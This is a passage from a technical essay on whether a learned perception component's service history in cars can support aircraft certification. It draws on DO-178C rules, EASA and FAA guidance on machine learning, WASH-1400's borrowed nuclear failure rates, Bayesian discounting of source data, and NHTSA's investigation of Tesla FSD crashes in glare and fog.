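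The handbook's questions, slightly reworded, give a less favourable picture:

| Group | Question | Answer for the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reporting | Do the records identify the software version? | Yes, from the update logs | Positive |
| Problem reporting | Does the product announce its own errors? | No, a missed vehicle produces no message | Negative |
| Problem reporting | Has anyone reviewed harmless faults for danger in the new use? | Not yet. A false alarm that briefly slows a car might make an aircraft abandon a landing | Missing |
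| Operation | Is the new use similar to the old? | No, the aircraft looks down from much farther away and approaches much faster | Negative |
| Operation | Did users catch errors before they had consequences? | Drivers braked in time, but few of these cases are on record | Missing |
| Environment | Are the computers similar? | The aircraft's computer is still undecided | Missing |
| Environment | Are the safety requirements the same? | No, the car's designers could count on an attentive driver | Negative |
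| Time | Is the measure of service appropriate? | The fleet logs hours and miles, but nobody has counted approaches to stopped vehicles | Missing |
| Time | How much of the service is applicable? | None of it includes an approach to a runway | Negative |

The supplier could fill in most of the missing answers by searching the cars' logs for hard braking by drivers, estimating how many stopped vehicles the cars passed, and testing the detector on the aircraft's computer. The negative answers about use and safety requirements reflect differences between the two jobs, so a larger fleet would not change them. The handbook excludes dissimilar operation from the calculation of service time, so none of the 36.5 million hours count.

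An assessor could object that this is too harsh because some of the detector's work, such as telling a truck from a shadow on tarmac, is common to both uses. With conventional software, the applicant might isolate a shared function and claim credit for it alone, but a neural network rarely has separate code for telling trucks from shadows.

### Why learned components strain the scheme

Comparing the ranges of the detector's old and new inputs cannot distinguish one kind of scene from another. Each pixel in an ordinary digital image has a brightness between 0 and 255, whether the image shows a motorway at noon or a runway at dusk, so the old range contains the new one and the check finds no gap. The scenes differ in how their pixels fit together, which ranges don't capture. Under DO-178C, a service history should also have exercised the relevant permutations of input data. An engineer can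 list these for a program with a dozen switches, but not for a detector whose inputs are images of runways.

The handbook's reason for valuing long service is also weaker here. More hours matter for conventional software because in each one the software may run code it has not run before. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network plays some part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage by the usual measures. By the same reasoning, the detector has run all its code by the end of its first drive. Further driving is informative only to the extent that it brings new scenes, and the record of hours doesn't show how many it brought.

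Software changes cause another difficulty. An engineer who changes one routine in a conventional program can often trace what the change affects and keep the service history for the rest. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight and so change its response to any image, including those the previous version handled correctly. Developers would find it hard to argue that a fleet's record with the old weights applies to the new ones without running both versions on the same data.

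The road record therefore fails one of DO-178B's six tests whether or not the supplier retrains the detector. If the supplier leaves the detector unchanged, the product keeps its road history, but that history includes no aerial views of runways, so it fails on relevance of the environment. If the supplier retrains the detector on aerial images, the product suits its new job better, but the history belongs to a different version and fails on effect of modifications.

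### Guidance on machine learning in late 2026

Regulators have not yet settled how to approve learned components of any origin. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as standards first. The agency has published concept papers on what it calls learning assurance, meaning planned steps to find and correct errors in how a model learns from data. An applicant must document the data, test the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and give a quantified bound on how well its performance carries over to new inputs. EASA will initially accept only models that finish training before they enter service, and none at level A or B. If the model moves to a different computer, the applicant must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat, because the earlier approval does not transfer automatically.

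The FAA settles new questions project by project. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D. The company submitted the network's design and intended conditions of use, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The evidence, as described, did not include use in another industry.

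The joint standard that should bring the two approaches together is late. EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE put a draft out for comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026. Supporting information and guidance on use cases should follow in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first release to cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

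EASA's own rules are also changing. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was working towards domain-specific requirements. A June research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no scheme in the EASA papers, the FAA's roadmap or the draft standard for crediting a learned component with service in another field. An overview by three engineers cannot prove that the documents exclude such credit, and an applicant could still propose a service history under DO-178C and negotiate. The committee has drawn on other industries for methods, using UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, and a French white paper that covers aerospace, rail and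 cars. The FAA wants to gain early experience in lower-risk settings, but the ones it names are all within aviation: experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

### The case for strictness and its cost

Regulators have good reasons to be strict. Ferrell and Ferrell note that applicants often turn to service history because they lack complete development records. A lenient rule would therefore favor the products that regulators know least about. They also warn that ordinary service is least likely to exercise error handling, which matters most when something goes wrong. And since there is no agreed measure of similarity, applicants must negotiate each claim with a regulator who knows the product far less well than they do. Requiring evidence about the development process is therefore a sensible default, at least for conventional software.

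The drawback is that an informative record can receive no credit. Mutuel and colleagues advise applicants to reconsider a history after any negative answer, so a record with one important difference may get the same credit as no record. The car detector's 36.5 million hours might show how often it misses a truck in rain at 80 metres, or that low sun causes more misses than fog. An aircraft designer would want to know both, though neither gives a miss rate for runways.

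This drawback is greater for learned components, because the process evidence that strict rules protect is weaker. Engineers can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement and measure which lines their tests have reached. For a neural network, they can do very little tracing and learn little from measuring coverage. The FAA has expressed concern that ED-324 concentrates on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model. If process evidence is weaker for a network than for a conventional program, evidence from operation ought to count for relatively more. But this supports giving more weight only to operation in conditions like the new ones, not to service on motorways when the new use is on runways.

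Where the old and new environments differ, the existing rules allow the applicant to compensate with additional verification. The handbook recommends identifying functions that the service history did not exercise and testing them. A list of failure mechanisms from the road can guide those tests, even if it earns no credit.

The rules don't give partial credit for an imperfectly matched record, discounted by how poor the match is. EASA's hardware memorandum came closest. At level A, its thresholds let 10 million hours in banks and telephone exchanges replace 900,000 hours in safety-related use, or about 11 hours for each safety-related hour. At level B, the same 10 million hours replaced only 90,000, or about 111 for each. The type of component could be identical in both cases, so the difference between the ratios cannot reflect how similar the two environments were. It looks like a by-product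 of round numbers. A defensible discount for a detector would have to start from how far its failure probability could differ between road and runway.

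## Nuclear power's use of failure rates from other industries

By 1975, nuclear engineers were estimating failure rates from records that only partly matched their reactors. That year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, which estimated how likely a serious reactor accident was. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke each possible accident into a chain of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start, and combined the probabilities. This required a failure rate for every component, and commercial reactors had not run long enough to provide them. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says General Electric tried and failed to estimate accident probabilities for the Hanford reactors in the 1950s, partly for lack of operating experience.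 Rasmussen's team borrowed rates from other industries and used wide ranges to allow for the mismatch.

### How the study set its ranges

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) drew its failure rates from reactors and from sources outside nuclear power, including the US Navy and Air Force, NASA and general industry. For each component, the study team plotted the values from these sources, judged how much weight each deserved, and chose a range that covered about 90 per cent of them. The sources usually agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, so most of the ranges were that wide. The team then assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, so each range extends by the same factor above and below its median, or middle value.

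A conventional reliability study would have tried to match each component's manufacturer, voltage, temperature and humidity. Rasmussen's team could put most pumps in one group because they needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten. They warned that the same data might be too crude for general reliability work.

The team checked the borrowed values against reactor data. The 17 plants that had operated throughout 1972 reported 303 relevant failures. For example, their 51 emergency diesel generators were each tested about 12 times a year and failed 21 times in total. That is about 3.4 per cent of attempts, within the study's range of 1 to 10 per cent. The team noted that better nuclear data would have allowed narrower ranges.

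The study's team also moved some ranges up or down. In industrial sources, diesel generators failed 1 to 10 times per 10,000 running hours, but the study's range for emergency use was 3 to 300. For pumps, the median was 3 failures per 100,000 hours in normal conditions and 100 in the heat and pressure inside the containment building after an accident. The higher figure was based on a limited series of tests and on pumps in very hot test reactors. The team raised the median to reflect a known difference in conditions, and still allowed a factor of ten either way for what they didn't know.

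Pipe ruptures depended most on outside data. Commercial reactors had accumulated about 150 years of operation without a catastrophic break in the main cooling circuit, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 2 per cent a year. This was far too high to be useful. General Electric, however, had studied non-nuclear power stations over about 9,000 plant-years and found 399 pipe failures, 19 of them complete or nearly complete breaks. That is 0.0021 breaks per plant-year. About 5 per cent of a reactor plant's piping consisted of large pipes whose rupture would drain coolant from the reactor, so the team's estimate for those pipes was roughly

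0.0021 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0001 per plant-year

or one rupture in 10,000 years. A British survey offered a closer match, because it counted only systems less than 30 years old, with working pressures above 150 pounds per square inch and built to a high standard. For the largest pipes the study settled on a median of 1 in 10,000 and a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A count of 19 breaks is by itself uncertain by a factor of only about 1.5 either way. Most of the width therefore allowed for differences between the sources and reactors, and among reactors.

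### How the ranges compared with experience

Critics soon objected that the ranges were still too narrow. In 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. Industry defenders replied that the bounds might be too narrow, but not necessarily by much, because commercial and naval reactors had run long enough to limit how wrong the estimated probability of a core melt could be.

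Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 1982 review of a decade of incidents at US reactors allowed a more direct test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, later compared the resulting frequencies with WASH-1400. Most fell outside WASH-1400's 90 per cent ranges, when only about one in ten should have. The industry disputed Oak Ridge's reading of the incidents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the industry's risk figure for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was less than 1 per cent of the regulator's, and the industry did not calculate a higher risk than the regulator for any of the events. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, attributes the gap to immature models and scarce data.

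Two sets of experts can differ a hundredfold over one fire, so even "observed" frequencies of rare events are partly estimates. Cooke's comparison also concerned whole safety systems and accident sequences, whose failure rates depend on operators and shared causes as well as on individual pumps and valves. It is therefore good evidence that the study was overconfident, but weaker evidence that the borrowed component rates caused the overconfidence. The National Academies similarly concluded that engineers had enough data on valves to estimate how often they fail, but could never be certain of having identified every sequence that leads to an accident.

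Later risk assessors responded by widening the ranges for component failure rates. One common method kept the limits of a WASH-1400 range but treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. If the original 90 per cent range extended a factor of 10 either side of the median, the new one extended a factor of about 90.

Analysts widened failure rate ranges to correct for experts who trusted their own estimates too much. Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, argued that this usually went too far. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the method that WASH-1400 introduced to nuclear power.) In one case, the most the data could justify was treating the limits as the 12th and 88th percentiles, which would make the same range extend a factor of about 25 either way. Martz proposed estimating the spread from the data instead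 of choosing a percentile by convention. Apostolakis (1985) took up the dispute in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?*

### Plants as members of a population

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates how much failure rates vary between plants by treating each plant's rate as a draw from a population of rates. The true rates differ because some plants have better pumps or maintenance, but they cluster around a typical value. The more tightly they cluster, the more informative one plant's record is about another's rate.

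The simplest version uses two distributions. Given a plant's true rate λ, the number of failures x in t hours follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when failures occur independently at a constant rate. The population of rates follows a gamma distribution with parameters k and h, which serves as the prior for any one plant. As functions of λ, the two are proportional to

prior: λ^(k − 1) × e^(−hλ)

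data: λ^x × e^(−tλ)

Multiplying them gives λ^(k + x − 1) × e^(−(h + t)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The update therefore only requires adding failures to failures and hours to hours:

k becomes k + x, and h becomes h + t

The posterior mean is (k + x) / (h + t). The population in effect adds k failures in h hours to the plant's own record of x failures in t hours.

The size of that contribution depends on the population's spread. A gamma distribution's standard deviation is its average divided by √k, so a wide population has a small k. Suppose pumps average one failure per 100,000 hours across all plants, and one plant has had 3 failures in 50,000 hours, or 6 per 100,000. If the standard deviation is half the average, k is 4 and h is 400,000. The estimate for the plant is then 7 failures in 450,000 hours, or about 1.6 per 100,000, which treats most of the plant's excess failures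 as chance. If the standard deviation is twice the average, k is 0.25 and h is 25,000, and the estimate is 3.25 failures in 75,000 hours, or about 4.3 per 100,000.

The assessor usually doesn't know k and h. A two-stage analysis first estimates them from the records of all the plants, then updates the resulting population distribution for the plant in question. An empirical Bayes analysis like Martz's fits the population distribution to the data, while a fully hierarchical one also gives k and h a prior and carries the remaining uncertainty about them into the result. In *Is Probability of Frequency Too Narrow?*, Martz expected both methods to become more common and thought they required a broader framework for nuclear risk assessment. Martz (1995) pointed out that even a detailed plant record often contains only an estimate of the hours or demands, and that ambiguous incident reports make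 the number of failures uncertain.

The model also assumes that the plants are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the records, the assessor has no reason to expect a higher rate at any particular plant, so swapping the plants' names would not change the assessor's expectations. The plants don't have to be identical. But if one plant pumps seawater and the others pump fresh water, the assessor has a reason to expect more corrosion at the seawater plant, and should include the type of water in the model or leave that plant out.

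Nuclear power had enough similar plants to use such methods, and its own records gradually replaced much of the borrowed data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used plant data from 1998 to 2002 to estimate failure probabilities for about 150 combinations of component and failure type.

### Discounting a source record

An assessor with only one source and one target can't estimate a population, but can still discount the source. A power prior does this by counting the source data at a weight a between 0 and 1. The name comes from raising the source's likelihood, the probability of its data at each possible failure rate, to the power a. For Poisson data with x₀ failures in t₀ hours, this has the same effect as multiplying both numbers by a:

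(λ^x₀ × e^(−t₀λ))^a = λ^(a x₀) × e^(−a t₀ λ)

At a = 1 the assessor treats source hours as if they were target hours. At a = 0 the source has no influence.

Suppose the source has 10 failures in 1,000,000 hours and the target has 1 in 20,000. With a flat starting prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, the most probable rate is

(10a + 1) / (1,000,000a + 20,000)

The last column gives the rate that the posterior puts at 95 per cent probability of not being exceeded.

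| Weight a | Source data as counted | Estimate per hour | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 failures in 1,000,000 hours | 0.000011 | 0.000018 |
| 0.1 | 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 0.000017 | 0.000052 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 failures in 10,000 hours | 0.000037 | 0.00016 |
| 0 | none | 0.00005 | 0.00024 |

The estimate varies almost fivefold with the weight, and the upper limit about thirteenfold. The target data are not enough to determine the right weight. If the source's rate applied exactly, the target would still have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in 20,000 hours, so one failure is only mild evidence of a difference.

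A weight is hard to judge directly, but it implies a claim about how much failure rates vary between domains. Let s be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate across the population of domains. A source with x₀ failures measures the logarithm of its own rate with a variance of about 1/x₀. The target's logarithm differs from the source's with a variance of 2s², because both are draws from the population. A discounted record of a × x₀ failures has a variance of about 1/(a x₀). Setting this equal to the sum of the other two gives, roughly,

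a = 1 / (1 + 2s²x₀)

With 10 source failures, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to an s of 0.67, so domains typically lie within a factor of about 2 of the population's middle value. A weight of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of about 9.

The formula also limits how much a large source record can contribute. As the number of source failures grows, the right weight falls, and the discounted count a × x₀ never exceeds 1/(2s²). If domains typically vary by a factor of 2, that limit is about 1.04 failures. A car fleet with 10,000 recorded misses would then count for about one miss in the target domain, because more driving doesn't reduce the remaining uncertainty about the difference between domains. An assessor who kept a weight of 0.1 would count 1,000 misses and be far too confident in the result.

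WASH-1400's range for the failure rate of large pipes implies a similar discount. The range extends a factor of ten either way, which is about as uncertain as a rate estimated from half a failure. WASH-1400 therefore in effect gave General Electric's 19 breaks a weight of about 0.03, although part of the range's width allowed for variation among reactors.

### Choosing a weight for perception

A perception engineer can't learn the spread between domains the way nuclear engineers learned the spread between plants. Suppose an assessor knew the exact miss rates in three domains, such as cars, trains and delivery drones, and the logarithms of those rates had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 3. If the rates are log-normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true spread runs from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of about 1,000. With 30 plants and the same observed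 spread, the interval would run from 2.4 to 4.4. In practice, the miss rates are uncertain too, which makes the three-domain interval even wider.

Cars alone offer plenty of units, such as models, cities and software versions, and a hierarchical model could estimate how much miss rates vary among them. That could help predict the miss rate of a new car model in a familiar city. It wouldn't show how much miss rates differ between roads and airspace, because all the data come from roads. Cars and aircraft are also not exchangeable, since an assessor knows in advance that an aircraft must detect objects from farther away and that the sun and the background will look different.

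An assessor should correct for such known differences before applying a weight, as Rasmussen's team did when they raised the failure rate for pumps in hot containment buildings. If low sun is more common in the target domain, the assessor should first recalculate the road miss rate using the target's operating profile. A small weight can't replace this step, because it reduces the source's influence without correcting its estimate. Discounting also doesn't help if the record doesn't cover the condition that matters. Even with a weight of 0.01, Ariane 4's clean flights would have slightly lowered the estimated failure rate for Ariane 5, although they contained no evidence about the overflow.

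In principle, the errors in past estimates could show objectively how much to discount a new one for the differences that remain. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* compares earlier estimates in nuclear physics, environmental measurement, and energy and population forecasting with what later proved true, and uses the errors to decide how much to widen current uncertainty ranges. The method requires a collection of old estimates with known outcomes. Engineers have very few published estimates of aircraft perception based on road data, and even fewer have been checked against flights.

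The weight is therefore a judgement that the assessor has to defend, and it helps to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the aircraft in the example must have a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours, with 95 per cent probability. The upper limit in the table meets this requirement at a weight of 0.1 but not at 0.01, and the smallest weight that meets it is about 0.03. By the formula above, the assessor must then argue that failure rates in comparable domains, after correction for known differences, typically lie within a factor of about 3 of their middle value. Other engineers can challenge that claim with physical evidence about range, lighting and backgrounds, which would be hard to do if they were given only the weight. An assessor who can't support even a rough range for the weight can set it to zero, or use a method that calculates the worst case among all priors consistent with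 a few stated beliefs.

Rasmussen's team also had an easier standard to meet than most designers of aircraft perception. The study needed only the order of magnitude, so a range spanning a factor of 100 was acceptable, and data from 17 nuclear plants gave some protection against gross errors. A landing aid, by contrast, might be allowed to miss an obstacle only once in ten million approaches. An estimate from road data that is uncertain by a factor of ten either way would be useful for planning tests, but it could show that the aid meets this requirement only if the estimated miss rate were at least ten times lower than the limit.

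## The US investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Rasmussen's team could discount the failure rates it borrowed because the records behind them usually included hours or plant-years of use. Defect investigations of cars often have no such figure. The investigation most relevant to a camera on an aircraft concerns Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone while the driver supervises. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras and the car warned the driver too late or not at all. The investigation provides good evidence that this failure happens, but almost no evidence of how often it happens.

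### From preliminary evaluation to recall

US law requires carmakers to notify NHTSA of defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk. The agency can also investigate on its own initiative, through its Office of Defects Investigation. A government audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found shortcomings in how the office analyses possible defects, so the absence of an investigation is weak evidence that a product is free of defects.

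An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA staff use complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's answers to assess how widespread and serious a problem is. They then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which studies the cause and any fixes more closely. After that, NHTSA can close the case or seek a recall. It also opens recall queries to check whether a recall fixed the problem.

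An earlier Tesla case went through all these stages. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver assistance system, hit stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case in June 2022. In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly all the cars it had sold in the US and updated their software. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, NHTSA then closed the case and opened a recall query because it had found crashes after the recall.

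That case also shows that a raw crash count can far exceed the number of relevant failures. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the circumstances were unclear or Autopilot was not fully engaged. Of the remaining 467, only 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle in the Tesla's path. The others involved a loss of grip or drivers who had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. Using 956 as the number of missed obstacles would therefore have given a figure at least four times too high.

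NHTSA has to decide whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A clear failure mechanism and a few serious crashes can be enough to decide this, so an investigation may succeed without producing a failure rate.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA learned of most of the crashes in the FSD case through its standing order on crash reporting. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It sets different rules for Level 2 systems such as FSD, which assist the driver and need constant supervision, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some circumstances.

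| | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | System engaged within 30 seconds before the crash | Same |
| Report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Same, plus any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
| Report monthly | Nothing | Lesser crashes, generally with property damage above $1,000 |

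The threshold for reporting driver-assistance crashes used to be lower. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) lists tow-aways among the original criteria. Since June 2025, if a Tesla on FSD hits another car in fog and needs a tow, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla does not have to report it. Counts from before and after that change are therefore not comparable.

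A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it from any source, even if the account is unverified. Crashes it never learns of go unreported. Ford heard about the fatal Philadelphia crash a month later, from federal investigators, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. It learned of another fatal crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks afterwards. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the system to transmit crash information. The NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of any federal requirement for cars with partial automation to record such data.

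Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Anyone using the crash to estimate reliability in another domain would need these details.

### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. It had identified nine by 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). One crash killed a person and another injured someone. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly because the later phase includes newer model years. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

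The alleged defect is in the software that NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras' visibility is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes in similar conditions through Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

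The system thus missed an object and, at the same time, failed to detect that its sensors were impaired. Both functions presumably depend on the same cameras, so glare can make both fail at once, much as one overflow disabled both of Ariane 5's sensor units.

Tesla has defended the system on several grounds. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the camera's problems with glare. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which implies that the driver should have braked.

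NHTSA isn't satisfied with these answers. It is concerned that the updated software also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. It also thinks drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, and has asked Tesla about public statements that could have encouraged overconfidence, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

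NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions in July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. As of early December, neither Tesla's reply nor a recall decision appears to be public.

### Why nine crashes do not give a rate

A crash appears in this failure record only after a chain of events. A Tesla on FSD approaches a slower or stopped vehicle in poor visibility. The detector misses the vehicle, no timely warning follows, and the driver doesn't react in time. Someone then has to report the crash and connect it with visibility. The expected number of crashes on record is

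N × v × m × u × d × r

where N is the number of approaches with FSD on, v is the share in poor visibility, and m is the probability that the detector then misses the vehicle. The last three terms are the probabilities that the warning fails, that the driver fails to avoid the crash and that the crash gets into the record, each given the steps before it. An engineer designing another camera system wants to know m, but the public record reveals only the product of all six terms, which is about nine. Two invented sets of values show how little this narrows down m:

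| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches with FSD on (N) | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share in poor visibility (v) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Detector misses the vehicle (m) | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Warning fails (u) | 20% | 10% |
| Driver fails to avoid the crash (d) | 5% | 1% |
| Crash gets into the record (r) | 90% | 30% |
| Expected crashes on record | 9 | 9 |

The detector misses one vehicle in 10,000 in the first set and one in 67 in the second, a 150-fold difference. Chance variation in the number of crashes adds much less uncertainty. If the crashes occurred independently, a count of nine is consistent with a true average of about 4 to 17. More crashes would narrow that range but would not help determine which set is closer to the truth.

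The chain may also make the warning look less reliable than it is. A timely warning usually allows the driver to brake, so nearly every recorded crash will involve a warning that failed, whether the software fails to detect half of all impairments or one in a thousand.

#### Missing crashes

Seven of the nine crashes have report numbers under the reporting order. NHTSA lists Tesla as the source of the other two. According to the agency, Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has estimated how many crashes may have gone unreported.

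Late reports are a related problem. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months after it happened, so a count of reported crashes taken in early 2024 would have left out the most serious one in the case. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

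Complaints from owners don't fill the gap. NHTSA learned of none of the nine crashes from a complaint, but it learned of 44 of the 58 incidents that way in a separate investigation of FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Drivers can easily see that the car has run a red light, but in fog they may not know that the software should have warned them unless the car hits something.

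#### Changing software

The crashes also span several versions of the software. An overall rate would average those versions according to how much each was used, and might not describe any of them. Tesla's estimate that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes doesn't solve this. It is the company's own judgement of crashes that had already happened, and "may have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented". The sample is also so small that, even if the nine crashes were chosen at random and Tesla judged each one correctly, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

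#### Missing exposure

Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million cars gives one crash for every 356,000 cars, but many of those cars may seldom use FSD. Tesla has said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year. Dividing by that total would make the failure look far too rare, because it includes manual driving and countries outside the investigation.

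NHTSA had better information when it examined Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported about 100 crashes and no injuries. GearCrushers' *The Feds Close Tesla Smart Summon Probe After 97 Incidents* reported that this was a fraction of 1 per cent of millions of sessions. A session is close to a demand, so crashes per session is a meaningful failure rate, although owners probably did not report some minor scrapes.

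### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

The 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) cover much of what a rate would need. They correspond to the terms of the chain roughly as follows:

| Term | What NHTSA requested | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of FSD (N) | Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and model | The number of approaches to other vehicles, and mileage from before July 2024 |
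| Share in poor visibility (v) | No direct request | Mileage in fog, dust and glare |
| Detector misses (m) | Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The probability of a miss at shorter distances |
| Warning fails (u) | Counts of correct, missed and false detections of poor visibility, and the delay before each alert | Results on a realistic mix of road conditions |
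| Driver fails to react (d) | Reaction time studies and the reasons for changes to alerts | Reactions of ordinary owners in real fog or glare |
| Crash on record (r) | All known crashes in poor visibility with FSD on within 15 seconds of impact | Crashes that Tesla cannot identify |

Mileage by driving mode would be the biggest improvement because it would separate FSD from manual driving, but it would not give a crash rate in fog. Suppose FSD covered 5 billion miles and had ten crashes in fog. The rate would be one crash per 5 million foggy miles if 1 per cent of the miles were foggy, but one per 500,000 if only 0.1 per cent were. Tesla might be able to estimate the share of foggy miles by matching its cars' locations with weather records. Glare would be harder because it also depends on the direction of travel.

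Detection distances would be useful even without a probability. A car travelling at 70 mph and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 98 metres to stop. If its cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only 60 metres away in fog of a certain density, it will hit the vehicle unless the driver intervenes or the car has already slowed down. Ariane's engineers could have carried this kind of margin over from one rocket to the next. NHTSA has asked Tesla to include the visibility range or fog density for each figure, and another engineer could hardly use the figures without that information.

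The agency could use the detection counts to estimate directly how often the warning software fails on test data. If a test contains 1,000 impaired scenes and the software recognises 950, it misses 5 per cent. The agency wants these counts for two generations of the software, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also wants the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the data used to train and test them. If the test data had hundreds of fog scenes but only three dust scenes, an overall miss rate of 5 per cent would be little evidence of how often the software misses dust.

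NHTSA is also asking whether changes made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility affected the number of missed detections. It also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A less noticeable alert could lead to more crashes even if the cameras and detection software stayed the same.

NHTSA also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only vision, but doesn't quote it. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers, so a designer outside the company may never see the most important figures.

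### Whether the mechanism recurs across makers

If cars from several makers fail in the same way for the same reason, a designer in another field has more reason to expect that failure there. NHTSA's investigation of comma.ai looks like such a case at first. The company sells a windscreen-mounted device with cameras that runs driver assistance software called openpilot. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 devices on 21 September 2026. Cars with these devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, and the agency's first review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded" to them.

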